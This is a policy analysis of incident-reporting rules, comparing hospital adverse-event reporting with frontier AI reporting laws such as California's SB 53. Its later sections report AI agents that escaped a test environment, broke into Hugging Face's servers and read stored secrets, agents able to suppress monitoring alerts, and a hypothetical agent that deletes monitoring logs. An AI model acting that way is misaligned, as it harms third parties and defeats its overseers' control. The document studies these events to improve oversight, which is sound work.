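California hospitals must report a listed event within five days of detecting it, or within 24 hours if there is a continuing urgent threat. The state may fine a hospital up to $100 for each day a report is late, so a report that is a month late would cost at most about $3,000. But a report may lead inspectors to a violation that puts patients in immediate jeopardy, and the fine for a first violation of that kind can reach $75,000. The fine for lateness is therefore too small to matter much to a hospital that fears an inspection.

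Pennsylvania's letter gives the patient information the hospital might prefer to keep private. This may be one reason, deliberate or not, why hospitals filed many returns to surgery as incidents. But the letter was probably not the main obstacle to reporting in 2008, because in the federal sample Pennsylvania's hospitals reported a few of their reportable events and hospitals elsewhere reported none.

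The effect of each of these three consequences is hard to measure separately. Each applied to every hospital in the state, alongside the other duties in the same law, so there is no obvious comparison group. A rise in reports could mean more harm, better detection or more honest reporting.

Consequences also directly influence reporting only when staff have recognised an event. In the federal study, staff had apparently not identified most of the unreported events as incidents, so fear of fines or letters was probably not why those events went unreported. Penalties might still have reduced reporting indirectly by discouraging hospitals from looking for incidents.

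### Who decides what the event was

Under each of the AI laws, the company decides whether an event qualifies. If it decides that the event does not, it sends no report, and no official gets to review the decision.

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four items for Illinois. Neither list includes any of the three requirements that distinguished the strongly regulated hospital states, so a developer does not have to identify the relevant logs, describe the event in detail or give its cause.

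Companies must report much more under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to act legal, the first report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected and the available evidence of the model's involvement. The final report must add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years. An official with this information could conclude that the company had chosen too mild a category, but the company still decides whether to file.

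Alternatively, the company could report specified facts and the agency could classify them. Suppose a model deletes entries from a monitoring log. Under SB 53, the developer has to decide whether this was deception and whether it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under a factual rule, the developer would report the deletion, the model version, the time and the location of the surviving logs, and the agency would judge the risk. The developer could no longer avoid a report by concluding that the risk had not materially increased, though it could still dispute whether the deletion happened.

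Pennsylvania has part of this advantage because it also receives the reports that hospitals file as incidents and can find any that are in the wrong category.

An agency that classifies events needs staff who understand them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general need access to specialised expertise to evaluate incidents. An agency that classifies events would also receive many more reports, and if it had to investigate every event it classified as serious, an overworked agency might have its own reasons to classify events as less serious than they are.

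As a compromise, the developer could propose a category and the agency could change it. The law could then penalise a developer for withholding or falsifying facts but not for an honest mistake about the category. The developer would gain less by arguing for a milder category, because the agency would receive the same facts either way.

A company also has less control over classification when other people can report events. Wei and Heim describe the American system for recording collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which captures an estimated 91% of these collisions. Air traffic staff file 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% filed by others.

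California also accepts reports from the public, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Users can report harm they have suffered, but they are unlikely to know about a deleted log inside the company.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline is hard to apply unless the law says when the clock starts. Suppose a coding agent deletes part of a monitoring log on 1 March and hides the gap. An engineer notices something odd on 10 March and mentions it to a colleague. On 20 March the security team establishes that the agent was responsible. The company's lawyers take until 15 April to decide that the event meets the legal definition.

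| The clock starts at | Date in the example | Where it applies | How an organisation can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 March | Medicare's 48-hour window, which runs from admission | Only by recording a false date |
| Discovery | 20 March, or 15 April on the developer's reading | California's SB 53, and hospital reports in Minnesota and California | Postpone the investigation or the legal review |
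| Awareness | Between 10 and 20 March | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Keep the information away from the managers whose awareness counts |
| Reasonable belief | 20 March at the latest | Illinois's SB 315 | Leave the facts uncollected, or scattered among teams |

A clock that starts at the event is the hardest to manipulate, and it can reward an organisation for looking early. If a patient arrives with an infection but staff don't find it until the fourth day, for example, the hospital has to count the infection as its own. But such a clock works badly for a reporting duty, because some events stay hidden for months. A developer that discovered a theft of model weights long after the deadline would already have broken the law, which would give it a reason to hide the theft.

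SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. The developer can argue that discovery requires knowing that every part of the definition applies, including any injury or increase in risk. On that reading, a slow legal review postpones the deadline. Pennsylvania's rule for hospitals has a similar weakness, because the 24 hours for reporting a serious event begin only when the hospital confirms that the event occurred.

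An awareness clock can start without a formal conclusion, but drafters have to decide whose awareness within a company starts it. In hospitals, nurses usually spot an infection, while coders who may never have met the patient prepare the bill. Meddings and colleagues suggest that poor communication between them may cause some miscoding. In an AI company, the engineer who reads the logs and the lawyer who files the report may have just as little contact. A drafter could settle this by treating what any employee or contractor working on the model knows as known to the company.

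For deaths and infrastructure disruptions, the EU code also covers cases where a company reasonably suspects that the model was the cause. A company will usually have grounds to suspect this before it has grounds to believe it, so in practice this is the earliest point at which any of the AI rules starts the clock.

Illinois gives developers 72 hours from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The clock starts when the developer knows those facts, even if it has not concluded that there was an incident. The state could therefore use the security team's findings of 20 March to prove that a report was late, whatever the lawyers decided later. The test still has a weakness, because a developer can avoid learning the facts by not investigating the gap in the log.

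If the definition of a reportable event is open to dispute, so is the time when the clock starts. The developer in the example could say that the facts of 20 March established a deletion but no materially increased catastrophic risk. Stolen weights raise the same problem. Morrison Foerster's account of the Illinois definition includes California's condition that the theft result in death or bodily injury, which Crowell & Moring's summary omits. With that condition, even under the reasonable-belief test, the clock for a theft would start only when the developer had reason to believe that someone had been killed or injured.

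If the clock starts early, the rules must also allow the first report to be incomplete. The EU rules allow this, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more. Otherwise, a developer that is still investigating has a legitimate reason to delay reporting.

### Penalties, confidentiality and safe harbours for AI developers

California caps penalties under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

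Medicare's policy penalised hospitals for the infection itself, so an accurate bill cost a hospital more than an inaccurate one. Bastani and colleagues warn that larger penalties for infections could increase miscoding. The American AI laws fine developers for failing to report, so the warning does not apply in the same way to larger fines under those laws, provided there is a real chance that concealment will be discovered.

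Reporting can still expose a developer to penalties indirectly. In both states, a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published safety framework. If a model evades monitoring because engineers skipped a test that the framework required, an honest report could be evidence of that violation. The developer then has a reason to describe the event as too minor to report. The more detailed its framework is, the more violations a report might reveal.

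Employees make it more likely that the authorities will learn of a missing incident report. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California protects any employee who tells the authorities about one, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the developer should have filed it. Contractors do not clearly have this protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, but an employee can also sue. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, should add another way to find missing reports.

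California makes reporting less risky for developers by exempting incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, and Illinois will publish its own from 2029. Neither summary may reveal trade secrets or details that would weaken a developer's cybersecurity. California's officials may still pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

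This confidentiality should encourage reports of events that only the company knows about, such as a model that tampered with its monitoring. It matters less for a public disaster, because journalists and victims will already know what happened. But outsiders cannot check whether a particular event was reported, although patients in Minnesota can. Other developers may also learn little from a summary that omits the technical details they need to prevent the same failure.

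Developers cannot easily predict what a report will lead to. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. A developer might conclude that a report is harmless, or its lawyers might assume the worst and advise against filing in doubtful cases. The office could, with little effort, reduce the risk of such advice by publishing what it will and will not do with a report.

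The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by stating that, for general-purpose models, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Pennsylvania's law similarly says that a letter to a patient does not admit liability. Such a statement may reassure a company that has done nothing wrong, but it does not stop a regulator from investigating the facts in the report or fining the company for a breach they reveal. The law firm act legal also doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

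A safe harbour would go further by promising that a company that reports properly will not face a particular penalty. The American AI laws contain a provision that resembles one, which lets a developer comply with the state reporting rules by following a federal law or standard that the state has officially designated as equivalent or stricter. This could spare developers from filing duplicate reports, but it does not protect them from the consequences of what a report reveals.

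Aviation has a closer model. The Federal Aviation Administration waives the penalty for some violations if the pilot sent a report to NASA's confidential scheme within ten days. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the past five years cannot use it. The deadline helps the regulator by giving pilots a reason to report promptly.

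An AI law could adapt this by waiving a developer's fine for breaching its own framework if it reported the incident on time and disclosed all the relevant facts. Of the measures discussed here, this would do the most to remove the penalty for candour. The waiver would need similar limits, or a developer could ignore its framework and escape the fine by reporting each breach. Victims should still be free to sue, since they did not agree to the waiver.

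## Collecting events below the threshold without drowning in them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. There is no sign that anyone was hurt.

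OpenAI had seen two precursors. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

### What the authorities learned about the breach

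California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or damage on a huge scale. The other covers a model deceiving its developer, and breaking into another company's servers is not in itself deception.

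OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the EU reporting duty may not have covered all of it. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's rules may not reach the model most involved in the breach, which OpenAI used only internally. The EU rules are also hard to apply to milder events. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies.

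In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" might bring in some near misses. But in May the agents had got past OpenAI's own controls, not a third party's, so a developer could argue that the new wording did not cover the earliest warning. The wording also would not clearly cover what the agents did inside OpenAI, where they read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

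California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He did not rely on SB 53's reporting duty. He wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

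Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. If he is right, the state learned of at least 50 undisclosed incidents because it investigated a company that had already made headlines, serving it with a subpoena on 30 September. A developer that had as many similar incidents but no widely reported breach might never have had to disclose them to anyone.

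The suit may also make other companies less candid. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports, including one from October disclosing that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less. A system for collecting lesser events has to overcome this fear of disclosure, which American hospitals share.

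### Pennsylvania's three classes of report

Pennsylvania's 2002 law has three classes of report. A serious event injures a patient, an incident could have injured one, and an infrastructure failure is a fault in the building or its services that could seriously compromise safety, such as a long power cut.

The class determines who receives the report. The Department of Health, which licenses hospitals, receives reports of serious events and infrastructure failures. The Patient Safety Authority, which cannot license or fine anyone, receives reports of serious events and incidents. A near-miss report therefore goes to an agency that studies the problem and cannot punish the hospital. Pennsylvania requires reporting for all three classes, whereas the Institute of Medicine committee proposed voluntary reporting for lesser events.

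In a typical year, about 96% of the reports the Authority receives are incidents. At that rate, the 326,672 reports from 2025 would include roughly 314,000 incidents and 13,000 serious events. Incidents include both near misses and errors that reached a patient but did no significant damage.

One of these reports, from 2005, became the best-known example of learning from a near miss. A team almost didn't try to restart a patient's heart because the patient was wearing a yellow wristband. In that hospital, yellow meant that the patient had asked not to be resuscitated. The nurse who put the band on also worked at another hospital, where yellow meant that staff should not draw blood from that arm. A colleague noticed the mistake in time, and the team revived the patient.

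The Authority then surveyed the state's hospitals. About four in five of those that replied used coloured wristbands, and the colours had no consistent meaning. The Authority published a warning in December 2005. A group of Pennsylvania hospitals agreed on a common set of colours, and hospitals in other states did the same. In 2008 the American Hospital Association asked all its members to use red for allergies, yellow for a risk of falling and purple for patients who did not want resuscitation.

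The event would not have met a severity threshold, because the patient survived without lasting injury. It probably would not have been on a list either, since nobody had thought of wristband colours as a hazard. The first hospital could have retrained the nurse, but the danger came from a difference between two hospitals, and only an organisation that heard from both could do much about it.

Something similar may be true of AI developers. After OpenAI announced the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed these incidents. If OpenAI had sent a short report in May to an agency that passed on the warning, the other companies could have checked their own test environments two months earlier.

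The wristband case is a single success, and people remember it because it worked. Nobody has a good estimate of how many patients the new colours have saved. Pennsylvania's records are also incomplete despite its wide definition, since its hospitals did not report most of the reportable events in the federal sample. The state's incident reports can therefore reveal a hazard but cannot measure how common it is.

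### England separates recording from investigating

The National Health Service in England used to decide which hospital events to investigate mainly by the harm they had caused. Under its Serious Incident Framework, last revised in 2015, an unexpected or avoidable death or serious injury normally led to a full investigation, which the hospital had to finish within 60 working days. A hospital could also treat a near miss as a serious incident if it might have been disastrous.

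This meant hospitals investigated the same kinds of event repeatedly. A hospital where 30 patients a year broke a hip in a fall might write 30 reports, each under deadline, and reach much the same conclusion in most of them. But a mix-up between two similar-looking drugs could get little attention if a nurse happened to catch it in time.

NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022 and expected hospitals to adopt it by autumn 2023. The framework abolished the category of serious incident. Each organisation now studies its incidents, complaints and other data, and writes a plan that sets out which problems it will examine and how. It can investigate a harmless event in depth if there is a lot to learn, and can discuss a routine fall briefly as a team or add it to a review of many falls. Some investigations remain compulsory, including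 those for never events and for deaths probably due to problems in care.

A separate national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, collects the records. It replaced both a database that had operated since 2003 and the system hospitals used to report serious incidents. Staff can record an incident whatever its outcome, a risk that has not yet led to an incident, or an example of good care.

England therefore separates the decision to record an event from the decision to investigate it, which a harm trigger combines. Staff record a wide range of events, and the organisation later chooses a few to investigate. A drafter of an AI law could do the same by requiring a short factual notice for many events and a full root cause analysis for only a few. A developer would have less reason to dispute whether an event was reportable if the notice took 20 minutes to write and did not automatically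 lead to months of investigation.

The new framework's weakness is that hospitals choose their own priorities, so they could avoid the subjects that embarrass them most. Local health authorities have to agree to each hospital's plan, which gives some protection, but AI developers have no equivalent overseer. An AI law should probably let the agency that receives the notices require an investigation. There is not yet good evidence that the framework has made English patients safer. It is a reasonable response to the old system's faults, but the evidence for those faults is stronger than the evidence that the framework fixes them.

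### Whether near misses share causes with disasters

Collecting minor events makes sense only if they reveal something about major ones. People usually trace this idea to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who estimated in 1931 that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety officers have drawn these ratios as a triangle ever since.

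People have drawn two claims from the triangle. One is that the proportions are stable, so halving minor accidents will roughly halve deaths. The other, called the common cause hypothesis, is that minor and major accidents arise from the same kinds of failure. A near-miss system depends only on the second claim. The wristband report was useful because of what it described, and it would have been just as useful whether hospitals had 50 such mix-ups for every death or 5,000.

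The best direct evidence that near misses and harmful events have similar causes comes from British railways. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) sorted the causes of railway events into 21 types and compared events that killed or injured people, events that only damaged property, and near misses. The proportions differed significantly for only three of the 21 types. The federal Medicare study also supports this, since many of its milder cases of low blood sugar could have become serious.

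Other studies have found differences. Simo Salminen and colleagues (1992) studied serious workplace accidents in Finland and concluded that the fatal ones tended to have different causes from the rest. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared US airlines and found that passengers on those with more non-fatal incidents did not face a higher risk of death and, if anything, faced a slightly lower one. That result mainly weakens the claim about stable proportions. It may also reflect better reporting by the safer airlines.

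A company can badly misjudge its safety by relying on the wrong minor events. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But injuries such as slips and cuts have little to do with process hazards such as the pressure in a distillation tower. A near-miss system at the refinery would have helped only if it had collected relevant events, such as earlier occasions when a vessel overfilled.

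The evidence therefore supports collecting lesser events that could plausibly have become the disaster in question, but gives little reason to collect events just because they were mild. For a frontier AI developer concerned about loss of control, the events worth collecting include an agent leaving its test environment and doing nothing further. A chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours may matter for consumer protection, but even a thousand such errors would reveal very little about loss of control.

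The Hugging Face case fits this reading, since the agents in May and July did similar things and the later ones went further. It is weak evidence on its own, though, because people looked for the warnings after the breach, when they knew what to look for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the breach as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified. If OpenAI also had 80 or so other losses of control, then most of them did not end in anything comparable, and an agency reading the May report could not have known that the May incident would.

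### When there are too many reports

Kaveh Shojania, a physician who studies patient safety, argued in *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems* (2008) that hospitals had put great effort into collecting reports but had improved little as a result. Reports capture only a small and unrepresentative share of events, so it is almost impossible to tell from a rise or fall in their number whether care has become safer. Carl Macrae, who has studied incident reporting in airlines and hospitals, made a related criticism in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016). In his view, healthcare copied aviation's habit of gathering reports but not the staff of investigators who made it useful by following up the important ones. Hospitals came to treat a large number of reports as a success in itself.

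English data support much of this. Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million reports that acute hospitals had sent to the national database over about a decade. About 70% described no harm, and 0.9% described severe harm or death. Hospitals' reporting rates were not significantly related to their mortality.

If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each of Pennsylvania's reports for 2025, the state would need about 50 full-time analysts just to read them. Those analysts would have no time left to call a hospital or test a theory.

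A language model can now read 300,000 short reports and group them by subject at modest cost, and England designed its new service partly with machine learning in mind. But Macrae's main complaint was that nobody investigated, and someone still has to interview the nurse and get two hospitals to agree on a colour. Automated sorting may also miss a report that fits no group. Events involving AI models add another difficulty, because Matias and Zhang warn that some models have incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators.

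An agency can reduce the load by reading a random sample. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports a year and studies 200 of them closely. If 2% of all the reports share a cause, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

or 98%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common problems. It is a bad way to find rare ones, because a unique report such as the one about the wristband would have only a 2% chance of being in the sample. The agency could compensate by asking reporters to mark any event that surprised them and reading all of those.

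Another way is to collect reports on a narrow theme for a limited time. For one year from September 2008, the Royal College of Anaesthetists and the Difficult Airway Society asked every NHS hospital to report major complications in managing patients' airways. They collected 184 cases, few enough for a panel of experts to discuss each one, and the findings led to recommendations on how to monitor patients' breathing. The method would work equally well for near misses. An AI agency might spend a year collecting every case in which an agent used a password or key that nobody had given it. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the theme, so the method would miss problems nobody thinks to look for, such as the one with wristbands.

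A law can also name the precursors that must be reported. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long screened reports from nuclear power plants for events that could have led to core damage. Its analysts estimate the probability of core damage given what went wrong, and class the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. This calculation depends on detailed models of how a reactor can fail. Nobody has such models for AI, so an AI law would have to describe the events themselves, such as an agent getting past network isolation or a monitoring tool that stops recording.

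Named precursors suit frontier AI better than they suit hospitals, because there are so few developers. Even if every leading company had as many losses of control as Bonta attributes to OpenAI, an agency would receive several hundred reports in all, and a small team could read each one. A looser definition could produce far more. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 an agent does something nobody asked for, such as renaming a file. A rule covering every uninstructed action would produce 1,000 reports a day from that company alone.

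### Proposals to extend AI reporting

GovAI's brief first recommends expanding mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigation of the most serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Much like Pennsylvania's system, these proposals would make reports of lesser events compulsory and try to make them safe to file. GovAI would go further by requiring outside investigators and checking that developers had fixed the faults. The hospital record supports that addition, because Macrae found a lack of investigation rather than of collection.

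California's state government published its own plans in November, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It is unclear from the summary whether the wider reporting would include near misses. As described, the plan is most like California's rules for hospitals, under which a report can lead to an inspection. Such a system is good at stopping a continuing danger, but it is less likely to attract frank accounts of events that nobody else knows about, because a developer might fear that reporting a near miss would lead to an order to shut down its best model.

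The federal government moved in the same direction in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three technical standards and cybersecurity agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

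These practices contain the most useful definitions so far for events without injury. In a "control incident", an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and undermines the rules or safeguards its operator relies on to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an outsider who manipulated the model. A "control near miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

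The escape in late May would probably have been a control incident under this definition, because the agents had compromised a restriction on their internet access. The word "significant" excludes the renamed files, but it also lets a developer dispute whether an incident qualifies. That matters less in a voluntary system, where a company that doesn't want to report can stay silent. The agencies' approach resembles the voluntary half of the Institute of Medicine's plan, but the committee wanted the law to keep those reports out of lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid AI incident report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer.

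The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues for keeping mandatory reporting narrow. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that overly broad definitions would generate enough reports to obscure the serious ones. The Forum would leave most near misses and precursors to voluntary sharing. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements. It also fears that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report.

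In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a federal database suggests the same division, with mandatory reports for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reports for near misses. Both proposals follow the Institute of Medicine's division between mandatory and voluntary systems. The Forum's exchange also resembles the patient safety organisations that Congress authorised in 2005, to which American hospitals can send reports under legal protection.

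The Forum is right about volume, as Shojania's and Macrae's criticisms show. But its argument is much stronger against a vague duty to report anything that might have been dangerous than against a short list of named precursors. Its members were already sharing information under an agreement when the agents escaped in May, yet Anthropic and Meta still had similar incidents. OpenAI may have told them something, but the public and regulators learned of the problem only after the breach. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

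*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more ambitious approach. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. Suppose the developer claims that its model cannot help a programmer without security training find and exploit a flaw in real software. If the model then helps such a programmer do this, the developer would have to report it, even if the programmer exploited a flaw only on their own computer and caused no harm.

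This is closest to Pennsylvania's infrastructure failures, because the trigger is the loss of something that was supposed to keep people safe. It also keeps the number of reports reasonable, since an event counts only if it undermines a stated reason for confidence. But the developer writes the claims, and could make them too vague for any event to weaken. Ortega's proposal covers only systems that the public can use, so it would have missed the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, although he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

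| Proposal | Treatment of events below the threshold | Closest healthcare design |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Mandatory reports of near misses, with independent investigation of the most serious | Pennsylvania's incident reports |
| OpenAI's request to California | Mandatory monitoring for conduct that could breach a third party's security | An event list entry without a harm condition |
| California's November report | Wider reporting, with state standards and shutdown orders | California's hospital reports, which can lead to inspections |
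| Federal practices of October 2026 | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses | The voluntary half of the Institute of Medicine's plan |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary sharing, so far among developers | Patient safety organisations |
| Ortega | Mandatory reports of any event that weakens a safety claim | Pennsylvania's infrastructure failures |

Healthcare's experience supports a compromise between GovAI's proposal and the Forum's. A law could name specific precursors, starting from the federal definition of a control incident, require a brief notice of each, and leave anything milder to voluntary channels. The agency would then choose which events to investigate, as English hospitals do. Under this rule, the May escape would require a notice but the renamed files would not.

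Who receives the notices would also matter. Pennsylvania hospitals report incidents to an agency that cannot punish them, but California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a developer's report to other state agencies, and the attorney general has just sued a developer based partly on the developer's own disclosures. To learn of near misses that only the developer knows about, California will probably have to promise not to use the notice itself as evidence in such a suit. The attorney general should remain free to prove the same facts from the company's logs.

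## Checking for missing reports and revising the definition

Suppose an AI law requires brief notices of escapes and failed safeguards, and in its first year one developer sends 30 and another sends two. The second developer may have safer models, or it may have overlooked the same failures, or noticed them and decided they didn't count. An agency cannot tell which from the notices alone, and neither can readers of California's anonymised annual summary. Hospital regulators have the same problem, and the best answer so far is to look for harm in a record that exists whether or not anyone files a report.

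### Searching patients' charts for clues

In a hospital that record is the patient's chart. Doctors and nurses write it in order to treat the patient, so it often contains evidence of harm that nobody thought to report. Because reading whole charts takes a long time, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit, developed a shortcut in 2003 called the Global Trigger Tool. A trigger here is a clue in the chart that harm may have occurred, such as an order for an antidote. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, set out the steps:

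1. Every two weeks, the hospital picks ten charts at random from adult patients who went home more than 30 days earlier.
2. Two reviewers, usually experienced nurses, separately scan each chart for triggers, for no more than 20 minutes.
3. A reviewer who finds a trigger reads the related notes to see whether medical care harmed the patient.
4. If it did, the reviewer grades the harm, from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death.
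5. The two reviewers agree on a joint list, and a doctor makes the final decision on the number of events and their severity.

For example, a blood test may show that the blood of a patient on a blood thinner is clotting far too slowly. This result is a trigger for the reviewer to check the patient's notes for harm. The reviewer counts an adverse event if the notes describe bleeding and a transfusion, but not if the patient never bled.

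In early tests, reviewers tended to choose shorter charts, so the sample was no longer random. The 20-minute limit removes that temptation, but reviewers miss some events in long charts. Reviewers do not judge whether harm was preventable, because opinions on that change as medicine improves, and a hospital's rate would change with them. The tool also leaves out most harm from failing to give patients treatment they should have received.

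Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared it with two cheaper methods. One was voluntary reporting by staff. The other was a set of federal indicators that search discharge codes for signs of harm. They applied all three to 795 patients who entered three large American hospitals in October 2004. American Medical News (2011) printed the results by severity:

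| Harm to the patient | Trigger tool | Discharge codes | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, needed a longer stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Staff reported four events, none of them a death or an emergency. These hospitals had invested heavily in safety and encouraged reporting, so an average hospital might do no better. At one of the three hospitals, a physician-led team also reviewed everything the hospital held on each patient. The trigger tool had identified 94.9% of the patients who suffered an adverse event, while discharge codes had identified 5.8% and staff reports had identified none.

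Several members of the research team had helped develop the tool. The study's total of 393 events is the sum of the three columns, so either the methods found entirely different events or the researchers counted some twice. Neither concern comes close to explaining a gap of 354 to four. But all these methods miss harm that nobody wrote down.

### What hospitals' own systems captured

In January 2012, HHS OIG published a similar comparison for the whole country. It asked hospitals whether their staff had entered the harm events from its 2010 study in an internal incident reporting system. All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system, but staff had reported 40 of the 293 events (14%), including only two of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability. Staff were no more likely to report serious events than temporary ones.

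HHS OIG asked administrators to explain each missing report:

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all harm events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report this type of event but did not this time | 25% |
| No error that staff could see | 12% |
| Expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| Little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| Not on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
| Happens often in hospitals | 8% |
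| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| Patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 86% because of rounding.) The administrators were explaining other people's decisions two years later, so their explanations are informed guesses. Even so, several match the arguments hospitals use to dispute a definition. The administrators HHS OIG interviewed wanted staff to report all harm, even if no one had made a mistake. Staff apparently added their own conditions, including a visible error and an unexpected result. An AI developer's engineers could add the same conditions to a rule that requires neither.

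Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, while an infection develops over days, and administrators worried that this difference steered money towards preventing the more visible harms. Even visible harms can go unreported, though. A September 2025 study listed in *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's index of its studies, found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

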